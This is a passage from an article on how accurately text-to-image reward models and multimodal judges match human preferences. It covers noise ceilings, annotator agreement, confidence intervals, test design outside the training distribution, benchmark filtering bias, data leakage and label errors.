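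The average doesn't show how often the judge recognised the better image, though. InternVL was right on 75.8% of the pairs in one order and 34.8% in the other, so it was right in both orders on somewhere between 10.6% (75.8 + 34.8 − 100) and 34.8% of them. A stricter score counts only the pairs that the judge gets right both times. Equal accuracy in the two orders doesn't prove that a judge is good either, as Idefics2 shows. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be steadier, which is easy to check with a second run.

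The requested rating scale can also affect a judge's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues changed the scale from 0–5 to 0–10, InternVL's accuracy rose from 27.6% to 75.8%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (61.3% to 61.5%). A prompted judge's accuracy therefore depends on the whole procedure, including the order and the scale.

### Ranking generators is an easier test

A reward model needs less precision to compare generators than to choose between two images. Each generator's score is an average over many images, so random errors largely cancel out. Researchers usually measure success here with a rank correlation. Spearman's version takes the difference $d$ between each generator's place in the human ranking and its place in the model's ranking. For $n$ generators,

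$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Xu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare rankings of six generators. CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, ranked the top four generators in the human ranking second, fourth, third and first, and placed the last two correctly. The rank differences are 1, 2, 0, 3, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 14/210 = 0.60$. ImageReward placed all six correctly, for a correlation of 1.00, but its accuracy on single pairs was only 65.1%.

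With only six generators, a perfect correlation can be easier to reach than it sounds, especially if some are far apart in quality. CogView2 won 74 comparisons, and the next-worst generator won 340. The result also depended on the prompts. When ImageReward scored the same generators on captions of everyday photographs, DALL·E 2 moved from third to first, and the correlation with the human ranking, which was based on real users' prompts, fell to 0.77.

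Kirstain and colleagues ran a larger test, with 14,000 user choices and 45 generators, counting each guidance setting as a separate generator. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and then did the same with each scoring model's predicted choices. PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with those from real users. ImageReward and CLIP-H had almost the same accuracy on single pairs (61.1% and 60.8%), but their correlations were 0.49 and 0.31, so accuracy and correlation measure different abilities.

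A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a reward model's score depends only on which generator made the image, apart from a little random variation. Images from generator A score near 3, those from B near 2 and those from C near 1. People prefer A's image to B's on 70% of prompts, B's to C's on 70% and A's to C's on 85%.

| Pair | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A against B | 70% |
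| B against C | 70% |
| A against C | 85% |
| Two images from one generator | 50% |

The model ranks the three generators perfectly and averages 75% on pairs from different generators, but it is useless for best-of-N selection, where all the images come from one generator. If half of a test consisted of same-generator pairs, the model's accuracy would be 62.5%.

Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. A reward model that overrates glossy images will still overrate a generator that produces them, even after 10,000 prompts. It can therefore have respectable accuracy on single pairs and still rank the generators in the wrong order.

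### The noise ceiling

No reward model can reach 100% accuracy on pairs that people disagree about. The highest accuracy possible given that disagreement is called the noise ceiling, and it can be found with a short calculation.

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular image in a pair, with $p$ at least 0.5 and no ties. Pick two people at random. Both choose the popular image with probability $p^2$ and both choose the other one with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability

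$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The best a model can do, if it doesn't know who is voting, is always choose the popular image. It then matches a single vote with probability $p$. If the test uses the majority of three votes as its label, the popular image wins when all three people choose it or exactly two do, which has probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$, two people agree 68% of the time. The best possible model matches one person's vote 80% of the time and the majority vote of three people 89.6% of the time.

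| Share preferring the popular image | Two people agree | Best model matches one vote | Best model matches a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 60% | 64.8% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% | 97.2% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, without having better taste than anyone. When one person predicts another's choice by giving their own, either may have unusual taste on that pair. A model that always picks the majority's choice is wrong only when the voter's taste is unusual. If a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular image, the model's advantage on that pair is $(2p-1)(1-p)$, which peaks at 12.5 percentage points when $p = 0.75$. Wu and colleagues give the same explanation, without the formula, for HPSv2, which learned from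 many annotators and can therefore predict average preferences.

The share $p$ differs from pair to pair, and most datasets have too few votes to estimate it for each one. But the overall rate of agreement is enough to put limits on the ceiling. If $A$ is the average probability that two people agree, the ceiling against single votes lies between

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\big)$$

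For a given level of agreement, the ceiling is lowest if people are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and highest if they divide in the same proportion on every pair. With 68% agreement, the ceiling could be anywhere from 68% to 80%.

Test designers can raise the highest possible score by choosing pairs with clearer answers. Chen and colleagues use verifiable faults so that an ideal reward model would be right on every pair. Jin and colleagues discarded 15% of the pairs left after an earlier filter because their three annotators gave conflicting preferences. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 95.3% agreement after filtering. High scores are easier to reach on such tests but reveal less about close calls between images from two good generators.

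The ceiling also assumes that the model has no information about who is voting. Suppose 80% of people always prefer photographs and 20% always prefer drawings. A model that gives each image one fixed score can't do better than 80%, but a model that uses each person's voting history could reach 100%. *Personalize at Test Time* takes this approach to learn the tastes of individual Pick-a-Pic users. Such a model is limited by how consistent each person is, not by disagreement between people.

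### How often people agree in the training datasets

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs from 40 prompts kept apart from the main data. Two annotators agreed on 65.3% of choices, as did an annotator and a researcher. Two researchers agreed on 71.2%. The agreement between annotators puts the highest accuracy a model could reach somewhere between 65.3% and 77.7%, so ImageReward's 65.1% may be much closer to the maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests. These limits are rough because the main test used different prompts, and its choices came from annotators selected for agreeing with the researchers.

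In that study, a single annotator's choice matched the group's only 53.9% of the time, which is odd because a group's majority should be easier to match than one colleague's choice. A researcher matched the group 73.4% of the time, as expected. The annotator figure may be low because each annotator was compared with an even number of colleagues and a split vote counted as a mismatch. Whatever the reason, 53.9% is not a safe estimate of a ceiling, although Wu and colleagues include it among their human baselines.

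For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers to predict the original users' choices. Under the half-point rule for ties, these people scored 68.0% and PickScore scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, meaning that it beats a person who doesn't know what the user had in mind. The scoring also slightly favours the models, because each model's tie threshold was tuned to maximise its points, while the people called a tie when they thought there was one.

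HPDv2's test set has much better data on disagreement, with ten annotators for every pair. Two annotators agreed 78.1% of the time, and one annotator matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. By the limits above, the ceiling for accuracy against single votes is between 78.1% and 87.5%. HPSv2's accuracy is 83.3%, so if it was measured against single votes, HPSv2 has little room to improve on this test. But Wu and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on this same test set, so this figure is somewhat too high.

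The 78.1% is an average over very different comparisons. Wu and colleagues also report agreement for each pair of image sources.

| Images compared | Two annotators agree | Ceiling against one vote |
|---|---|---|
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% | 61.6% to 74.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | 65.2% | 65.2% to 77.6% |
| DALL·E 2 and COCO photographs | 67.3% | 67.3% to 79.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% | 93.1% to 96.4% |

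People agree more often on which image is better when one generator is much better than the other. The highest score a reward model can reach is therefore high on a test with many such pairs, whatever the test's prompts or annotators.

HPSv2's accuracy is 83.3% on HPDv2 and 65.7% on the ImageReward test set, which it was not trained on. Most of this drop could come from harder pairs, since human agreement is also 12.8 points lower on ImageReward pairs. Those pairs contain only Stable Diffusion images, and when HPDv2's annotators compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, their agreement was 65.2%, almost the same as the 65.3% among ImageReward's annotators. Some of the drop may still be a real failure to generalise, and accuracy alone can't separate the two causes. A paper that reports a drop between datasets should therefore report human agreement on both.

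### The same images, labelled twice

Agreement also depends on the answers people are allowed to give. In the Open Image Preferences project, two groups labelled the same images under different rules. Hugging Face's *Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation by the 🤗 Community* (2024) describes the first round. Over 250 volunteers compared 10,000 pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, with about three responses per pair. They could choose either image, call both good or call both bad.

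A month later, Rapidata collected ten new votes on each of the project's 17,000 pairs, including 7,000 with no published votes from the first round. The post, *Crowd-sourced Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), reports that 49,241 annotators gave an average of 3.5 votes each, compared with 120 in the first round, when five people supplied roughly half of all responses. Rapidata's annotators had to choose one of the two images.

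| | First round | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| Responses per pair | about 3 | 10 |
| Annotators | over 250 | 49,241 |
| Options | either image, both good, both bad | either image |
| Anime and Manga | FLUX.1-dev better | FLUX.1-dev better |
| 3D Model | FLUX.1-dev better | Stable Diffusion 3.5 better |
| Photographic and Animation | tie | Stable Diffusion 3.5 better |

The rounds agree on most style categories, but the preference for 3D models reversed. *Crowd-sourced Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation* suggests the extra 7,000 pairs and the influence of a few prolific annotators in the first round as possible reasons. The rounds also differ in the tie option, so comparing them can't identify the cause. Restricting both rounds to the 10,000 shared pairs would rule out the extra pairs as an explanation. The reversal suggests that when reward models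 are tested, the correct answer in a category can depend on who labelled it.

Removing the tie option can by itself lower the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. Suppose 45% of people prefer the left image, 15% prefer the right one and 40% see no difference. If they can call a tie and the test drops those votes, the left image gets 45 of the remaining 60 votes, or 75%. If everyone must choose and the undecided people split evenly, it gets 65%, so the best possible accuracy falls by ten points. This fits with a pilot by Kirstain and colleagues, in which raters comparing two images agreed more when they had a tie option.

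Ten votes per pair are only an approximate substitute for a tie option. The argument for omitting the option is that a tie will appear as an even split, but when people are truly divided 50–50, ten votes split five to five only 25% of the time and at least seven to three 34% of the time. *Crowd-sourced Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation* measures alignment as the share of votes for the more popular image, a measure on which random votes would average 62%. Ten votes still give far more information than three and can easily distinguish a 50–50 pair from a 95–5 pair, but they often can't distinguish it from a 60–40 pair.

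### How much of a score is luck

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent pairs, the approximate 95% interval is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a reward model agrees with people on 54% of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from 50.9% to 57.1%. The model is probably better than a coin flip, but perhaps only barely. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 9,500 pairs.

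Pick-a-Pic's original test set has 500 pairs, so PickScore's 70.5% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The formula slightly overstates this margin because ties earn half points. PickScore's lead of 2.5 percentage points over human experts amounts to only 12.5 points out of 500. Kirstain and colleagues report PickScore's result as 70.5 ± 0.142, but the 0.142 comes from training the model three times with different random seeds. It measures variation between training runs and excludes the uncertainty from which 500 pairs were chosen for the test.

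The formula also works only for independent pairs, and pairs from the same ranking aren't independent. ImageReward's test set has 6,399 pairs, which would give a margin of 1.2 points if they were independent, but they come from only 466 prompts. If the pairs within each prompt were completely redundant, the margin would be 4.3 points. The true margin is somewhere in between. A common way to estimate it is to repeatedly resample prompts at random, keeping each prompt's pairs together, and measure how much the accuracy varies.

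Comparing two reward models on the same pairs needs a different calculation, because both models face the same hard pairs and the same careless votes. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between their scores, so only the pairs that exactly one model gets right can show which is better. If model A gets 56% and model B gets 54% on the same 1,000 pairs, treating these as two separate samples ignores this overlap. It gives a difference of 2 points with a margin of 4.4, which makes it look as if A's lead could easily be luck.

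| Result on 1,000 pairs | Models usually choose alike | Models often choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 520 | 350 |
| Only A right | 40 | 210 |
| Only B right | 20 | 190 |
| Both wrong | 420 | 250 |
| A's lead, with 95% margin | 2.0 ± 1.5 points | 2.0 ± 3.9 points |

The accuracies are 56% and 54% in both columns. In the first column, only one model is right on 60 pairs, and that model is A on 40 of them, which would be unlikely if the models were equally good. In the second, A is the one that is right on 210 of 400 such pairs, which is close to an even split. McNemar's test is based on these counts.

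Two reward models with similar backbones and training data tend to make the same mistakes, as in the first column, so a paired comparison can detect a small improvement that separate intervals would miss. The comparison requires both models' results on every pair, which a reader can't reconstruct from two published accuracies. When many pairs share a prompt, the resampling should again use whole prompts, keeping both models' results for each prompt together.

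## How is a test outside the training distribution designed?

A larger test measures accuracy more precisely, but the meaning of the result depends on how the designers chose the pairs. The pairs can differ from a reward model's training data in prompts, generators, voters or instructions. If the designers change only one of these, a drop in accuracy has one likely cause. Changing all four brings the test closer to how people will use the reward model, but the accuracy alone can't show which change caused a drop.

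| Design | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | generator, instructions, form of the prompts | some words in the prompts |
| Cross-dataset test | whatever the two datasets happen to share | usually prompts and voters, often generators and instructions |
| Controlled pairs | nearly everything within a pair | one known fault, and often the generators too |
| New generators and prompts | nothing by design | prompts, generators, voters and instructions |

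### New prompts for a familiar generator

The mildest test keeps the generator and changes the prompts. Lee, Liu and colleagues ran an early version in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023). They built prompts from templates that combine an object with a colour, a number or a background, such as two green dogs on a table. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated about 27,500 images, and labellers rated each one good or bad for whether it matched its prompt. The reward model learned to predict these labels from CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image. Unlike most reward models, it learned from labels for single images rather than preference pairs.

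Five of the 25 objects (bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf) appeared only in the evaluation prompts. To rank two images of four tigers, the reward model had to combine what it had learned about the number four from images of dogs and cakes with how CLIP already represented tigers. Its rankings matched human preferences on about 80% of pairs for these unseen prompts, which Lee and colleagues took as a sign that they might need a larger and more varied set of human labels.

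They also tested new images for prompts that did appear in training. This is a good control because the difference in accuracy between familiar and unseen prompts comes mostly from the new objects. They used the same setup to test a training method in which the reward model had to pick an image's real prompt from a list that also included altered versions, such as "blue dog" for a red dog. The method raised accuracy on both familiar and unseen prompts.

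But a score of 80% on these prompts is weak evidence of how the model would do on prompts in general, because every colour, number, background and sentence pattern in the test also occurred in training. The test covers new combinations of these parts, plus five nouns that were already common in the backbone's pretraining data.

### Votes from another dataset

A cross-dataset test is cheap because the votes already exist, but its designers don't choose what changes.

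One useful control is a reward model trained on the second dataset. HPSv2 has low accuracy on ImageReward pairs, but the ImageReward model does no better on them despite having trained on similar pairs, so HPSv2's result looks less like a failure to generalise.

HPSv2 and ImageReward also have different backbones, so this control is imperfect. A better design trains the same backbone once on each dataset and tests both versions on both. The results might look like this:

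| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 80% | 64% |
| Trained on B | 72% | 68% |

The model trained on A scores 16 points lower on B than on A, but only four points lower on B than the model trained on B. The four-point gap is the better estimate of the shift's effect because both models are tested on the same pairs, though it still includes the effect of any difference in labelling rules.

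### Pairs that differ in one respect

Designers can also build pairs in which one image has a known fault. Chen and colleagues do this in several ways in their benchmark, MJ-Bench.

Its pairs on faithfulness to the prompt come from existing votes in Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and the ImageReward dataset. A vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, checked each image for wrong objects, attributes, actions, counts and locations. A pair entered the attribute subset, for example, if the human-preferred image had no wrong attributes and the other had at least one. People then reviewed the selected pairs.

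To test how reward models judge image quality, Chen and colleagues damaged copies of good images. They blurred 700 copies, half with defocus blur and half with motion blur. In another 421, they used an inpainting model, which redraws part of an image, to distort a face, limb or object. The copies are otherwise unchanged, so preferring one to its original is plainly a mistake. However, a reward model that penalises blur may still be unable to choose between two sharp images with different lighting.

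The safety pairs also use edits. In some, an inpainting model added clothes to a nude figure. For 177 of these pairs, Chen and colleagues had a language model write a caption meant to make the nude version seem correct, for instance by describing it as a Renaissance painting. A reward model that favours images that closely match the prompt will lose points on these pairs even if it can recognise nudity.

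LLaVA was used to choose the faithfulness pairs, and a pair was included only if LLaVA detected the fault, so faults it tends to miss are under-represented. This may favour judges that detect the same faults as LLaVA, and Chen and colleagues tested several smaller models from the LLaVA family.

In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use 365 image pairs to test only whether a reward model can judge the positions of objects. GPT-5 writes a prompt with several objects, then changes one to three of the spatial relations, for example by moving an object from left to right. The same generator (Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage-2.1 or Seedream 4.0) draws an image from each version, and people check the results. The reward model scores both images against the original prompt and is correct if it gives the higher score to the image drawn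 from that prompt. Because both images come from the same generator, neither has a systematic advantage in style, and a reward model that judged only visual appeal would choose correctly about 50% of the time.

The number of altered relations also measures difficulty. All 12 models that Tang and colleagues tested were more accurate when the prompts differed in two or three relations than when they differed in one. This is the expected result if the pairs test spatial understanding.

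One of the 12 is SpatialScore, the paper's own reward model, which was trained on more than 80,000 pairs made in a similar way with the same three generators. The test is therefore in-distribution for SpatialScore, although the pairs are new, whereas the generators, the style of prompt and the question are all new to PickScore. SpatialScore's high accuracy shows that specialised training data help on pairs of this kind, but not that it would do as well with other generators or with prompts from real users. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is only about three pairs out of 365.

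### Building a test from new generators and new prompts

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) changed the prompts, generators, voters and instructions together. The text-to-image part, one of four in the benchmark, has 1,000 pairs.

The prompts come from the test splits of five benchmarks for image generators: 390 from EvalMuse, 278 from OneIG-Bench, 128 from R2I-Bench, 111 from WISE and 93 from RealUnify. Many call for complex compositions, legible text, reasoning or general knowledge. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark could be extended with prompts from everyday use.

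Eight generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and FLUX, produced the benchmark's images from its prompts. All eight are newer than the votes used to train PickScore and HPSv2. The separation is less clear for HPSv3, whose dataset includes images from FLUX.1-dev. In more than half of the benchmark's pairs, both images come from the same model.

Before collecting human preferences, Hu and colleagues used a panel of nine multimodal judges to remove easy image pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The team discarded a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts, meaning 17 or more, favoured the same image.

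Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair without knowing which generators had made the images. They rated each image for faithfulness to the prompt, overall quality and the correctness of any text in it, then gave written reasons before stating an overall preference. Hu and colleagues describe the preference scale as having seven points, but their form lists six answers, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Their cut-offs also fit six answers better, with ratings of 1 and 2 counting as a preference for B, 3 and 4 as a tie, and higher ratings as a preference for A.

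They removed a pair if its highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, if its average was between 3 and 4, or if the majority vote was a tie. Here is how the rules work on some invented ratings, assuming six answers:

| Ratings | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 5 | 5.3 | kept, A preferred |
| 6, 5, 2 | 4.3 | kept, A preferred by two votes to one |
| 6, 6, 1 | 4.3 | removed, ratings too far apart |
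| 5, 5, 1 | 3.7 | removed, average too close to the middle |
| 6, 4, 3 | 4.3 | removed, two of three votes are ties |

About half of the annotated pairs survived. On the text-to-image pairs that remained, the annotators agreed 95.3% of the time, excluding ties.

### What removing easy pairs does

Using a judge panel to remove easy pairs lowers the accuracy of almost any competent model. If 40% of the original pairs were easy, and a model got 95% of these and 65% of the others right, it would score 77% on all the pairs but only 65% after the panel removed the easy ones. A score on Multimodal RewardBench 2 therefore doesn't measure the share of everyday comparisons that a model gets right.

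The panel also removes pairs on which the judges agree with each other but not with people. If all nine judges prefer a glossy image that most people would reject, the panel drops the pair before anyone votes on it. The test therefore can't reveal mistakes that all the judges share, and a reward model trained on human votes gets no credit for avoiding them.

Hu and colleagues later tested all nine panel judges on the remaining pairs, which puts those judges at a disadvantage. If one judge disagrees with the other eight in both orders, only 16 of the 18 verdicts match, so the pair stays in the test. When the other eight are right, the test includes a pair that this judge gets wrong. A judge outside the panel can make the same kind of mistake, but its verdicts don't affect which pairs are kept.

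Suppose two judges are each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and only one of them is on the panel. The panel discards 400 pairs, of which the panel member had 390 right and the outsider had 370 right. On the remaining 600 pairs, the panel member is right on 410 (68.3%) and the outsider on 430 (71.7%), although the two were equally accurate before the filtering.

Hu and colleagues accept that the filter could introduce bias, but argue that the varied panel and the 90% threshold limit removals to nearly trivial cases, so no single model has much systematic influence. The threshold is strict. A judge that always picks the first image will choose a different image when the order is reversed, so two such judges would be enough to keep every pair in the test. But the panel is less varied than it sounds, because eight of its nine models come from OpenAI or Google. It has three GPT models, two Gemini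 models, three Gemma models and one Qwen model.

Neither point removes the disadvantage for panel members, and its size depends on how many pairs the panel discarded, which Hu and colleagues don't report. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied for second on the text-to-image pairs, were on the panel, but the highest scorer, Gemini 3 Pro, was not, so some of its lead of about four points could come from the filter. To check, Hu and colleagues could repeat the filtering without GPT-5's verdicts, score GPT-5 on the resulting pairs, and do the same for each of the other panel judges. They would need human votes on any of these pairs that the full panel had removed.

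### What removing disputed pairs does

Removing disputed and tied pairs raises the noise ceiling, here to between 95.3% and 97.6% by the limits given earlier. Those limits assume independent votes, but the company that supplied the annotators used automated checks to flag disagreements, and reviewers then compared the answers and corrected some of them. The annotators' original votes may have agreed less often than the final ones.

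Selecting pairs by annotator agreement also inflates the measured agreement, because the same votes are used for both. Suppose people divide 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and 50 to 50 on the other half, and the designers keep only the pairs on which three annotators are unanimous. They will keep 73% of the clear pairs and 25% of the evenly split ones. The three annotators agree on all the remaining pairs, but about a quarter of the labels are the result of chance. A new annotator would match the labels only 80% of the time, and the best possible model 87%.

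Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses different rules from this simple one, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But its 95.3% probably overestimates how often new annotators would agree with the labels. Collecting new votes on a sample of the finished pairs would settle this.

The two kinds of filter also widen the measured gap between models and people, because the panel removes pairs that are easy for models and the later rules remove pairs that are hard for people. Hu and colleagues contrast human agreement above 90% with 74.4% for the best judge on text-to-image pairs. Models may well be worse than people at this task, but part of that gap comes from the filtering.

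Prompted judges have another advantage over trained reward models in this test, which is that their instructions can be adapted to a new question. Hu and colleagues gave the judges instructions very close to the annotators' own criteria, but ran the reward models with the default settings from their official code. PickScore takes only a prompt and an image, so it can't be adapted in the same way.

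### Leakage into the training data

A test stops being out of distribution if its contents enter a model's training data. The worst case is a pair that appears there with its label. MJ-Bench's faithfulness pairs come from the datasets behind PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and the benchmark tests PickScore, ImageReward and a later version of HPSv2. Chen and colleagues name the datasets but not the splits when they describe how they selected these pairs. If some pairs came from the training splits, one of the three models would already have been trained on their labels.

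Overlap in prompts alone reveals less about the test, because the images and votes are still new. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) may be an example. It trains a judge to write its own scoring criteria for each prompt before comparing two images. Part of the training data comes from EvalMuse-40K, and EvalMuse also supplied 39% of the text-to-image prompts in Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which the paper reports 72% accuracy. The two sets may still have no prompts in common, especially since Hu and colleagues took the benchmark's prompts only from test splits.

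If there is an overlap, its effect on overall accuracy is probably small. An extra five points on the 390 EvalMuse pairs would add about two points overall. Comparing a model's accuracy on those pairs with its accuracy on the other 610 would give a rough estimate of any benefit. Hu and colleagues break down the judges' results by prompt source, which provides figures from other models for comparison.

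A search for identical prompts could miss an ImageReward prompt that ChatGPT had reworded for HPSv2's training set. Comparing prompts by meaning, using vectors from a language model, would find more reworded prompts. Images need a separate search because the same picture can appear under two different prompts.

The backbone's pretraining data is harder to check than the preference data because it may be enormous or secret. If the backbone is a commercial judge such as GPT-5, outsiders can't search that data. But a model that finished training before the designers made the test images can't have trained on them. Once the test is public, later models can train on it, and their developers can also use it to choose training settings.

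### Wrong labels

A label can be wrong even if nothing has leaked. An annotator may click the wrong image, or a processing error may attach an image to another image's prompt. Having several annotators label each pair protects against careless clicks, but not against errors introduced after they vote.

GenAI-Bench, another test based on human choices between generated images, gives an idea of how much this could matter. Kan and colleagues report that their larger model, which has nine billion parameters, scores 74.1% on the original test and 84.5% on a version called GenAI-Bench-Verified.

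Suppose the two versions differed only because some labels in the original were reversed. If a model's accuracy on correct labels is $a$ and a share $e$ of labels is reversed at random, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With $a = 0.845$, the measured accuracy would be 74.1% if about 15% of the labels were reversed. It would also be 74.1% if about 30% of the pairs had images attached to the wrong prompts, making their labels no better than chance. The verified version might also contain fewer close calls, in which case part of the difference would come from easier pairs rather than errors in the original. Distinguishing these explanations requires the list of changed and removed pairs.

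Wrong labels also shrink the measured gap between models. If 15% of labels are reversed, a perfect model scores 85%. Two models that would get 90% and 80% on correct labels score 78% and 71%, so a ten-point lead shrinks to seven. The better model's score drops more because more of its correct answers are marked wrong.

The method used to find label errors can bias the test. Rechecking only the pairs on which a strong model disagrees with the label reduces the reviewers' work, but it favors that model. Each correction turns one of the model's mistakes into a correct answer, while pairs on which it agrees with a wrong label are never reviewed and still count as correct answers. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the other pairs to estimate how many errors this method misses.

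### What the designers should publish

Most of these problems are manageable if readers know how the designers built the test. Hu and colleagues disclose most of that process, as the table shows by comparing what they report with what readers need to know.

| What to publish | Why it matters | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source and split of the prompts | to look for overlap with training data | five sources with counts, test splits only |
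| Generators and share of same-model pairs | to see which models trained on similar images | reported |
| Judges used for filtering | to see whose scores the filter may have lowered | all nine named |
| Pairs removed at each step | to see how unusual the remaining pairs are | about half at the human stage, no figure for the panel |
| Instructions to annotators | to compare with the instructions behind the training data | reported |
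| Human agreement | to estimate the noise ceiling | reported only after filtering |

The most useful addition would be a random sample of pairs drawn before any filtering, with several independent votes on each. Even 300 such pairs would be enough to estimate a model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons to within about five percentage points. They would also show how often people agree when the difficult cases are included, and how much the filters changed the ranking.

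The test's designers can't report overlap with training data on their own, because the overlap differs for every model. Whoever publishes a score needs to list the preference datasets the model was trained on, with their splits, and say whether anyone searched them for the test's prompts and images. If the training data are secret, the score should come with the model's release date and the date the test became public.

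## How accurate are reward models on prompts and images they were not trained on?

On a recent test with unfamiliar prompts and newer generators, the best-known reward models pick the image people prefer 54% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their developers reported 65% to 85% on familiar datasets. The difference doesn't reliably measure how much accuracy drops on unfamiliar data, though, because some reward models do better on certain unfamiliar datasets than on their own.

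### Accuracy at home and away

The table's MHP test set column comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other results come from Ma and colleagues. Bold marks results on test sets from a dataset the model was trained on. MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) is a CLIP-based reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on MHP.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | MHP | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
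| CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 48.6 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | **65.1** | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.5 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | **70.5** | 79.8 | 69.5 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | **83.3** | 65.5 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | **74.2** | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | **66.8** | **72.8** | **85.4** | not tested | **76.9** |

All but the HPDv3 column describe images from 2023 or earlier generators, so those figures are mostly of historical interest.

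Comparing a model's accuracies along its row is misleading because some datasets are easier than others. PickScore gets 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic, its own dataset, and 79.8% on HPDv2, which it never trained on. ImageReward also scores nine points higher on HPDv2 than on its own dataset. HPDv2 is easier because it has many pairs in which one generator is plainly better. It makes more sense to compare, within each column, the model that trained on that dataset with the best model that didn't. HPSv3 trained on four of the five datasets, so this comparison includes it only for HPDv3.

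| Test set | Trained on it | Best of the others | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | ImageReward, 65.1% | MPS, 67.5% | −2.4 points |
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore, 70.5% | HPS, 66.7% | 3.8 |
| HPDv2 | HPSv2, 83.3% | MPS, 83.5% | −0.2 |
| MHP | MPS, 74.2% | PickScore, 69.5% | 4.7 |
| HPDv3 | HPSv3, 76.9% | PickScore, 65.6% | 11.3 |

Among the older datasets, training a model on the same dataset it was tested on raised accuracy by less than five points, and sometimes not at all. MPS matched ImageReward and HPSv2 on their own test sets partly because its training dataset, MHP, also contains DiffusionDB prompts and Stable Diffusion images. HPS does better on Pick-a-Pic than its successor, HPSv2, possibly because it was trained on the choices of Discord users, who probably resemble Pick-a-Pic's volunteers more than paid annotators do.

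The lead on HPDv3, by contrast, is 11.3 points, by far the largest, and disagreement between voters is unlikely to explain the older models' low scores. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, and by their measure the annotators agreed more than those of HPDv2 (76.5% against 59.9%). CLIP without preference training does no better than chance.

Familiar data can't fully explain the lead, however. Ma and colleagues also trained CLIP-H on HPSv3's data, and it reached only 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly below PickScore and HPSv2, which were not trained on that dataset. On Pick-a-Pic it reached 63.9%, while PickScore, which has the same backbone, reached 70.5%. Either CLIP-H performs poorly when trained on such a mixture of datasets, or the training settings didn't suit it.

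A model can also reach high accuracy without using the prompt. The aesthetics predictor takes only the image as input, yet it gets 76.8% on HPDv2, more than ImageReward. This is possible because HPDv2's annotators were told to put attractiveness first.

Small gaps in these tables are not very reliable, because papers report different accuracies for the same model on nominally the same test. Wu and colleagues report 74.0% for ImageReward on HPDv2, while Zhang and colleagues report 70.6%. Their respective figures are 77.6% and 73.1% for HPS, and 65.1% and 71.2% for CLIP. Different versions of the test set or the models might explain these differences.

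### The same images with a different question

MHP can also be used to test models on different questions about the same images. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's single score with the annotators' answers on every criterion.

| Accuracy on MHP (%) | Overall | Aesthetics | Match with prompt | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
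| ImageReward | 67.5 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| HPSv2 | 65.5 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

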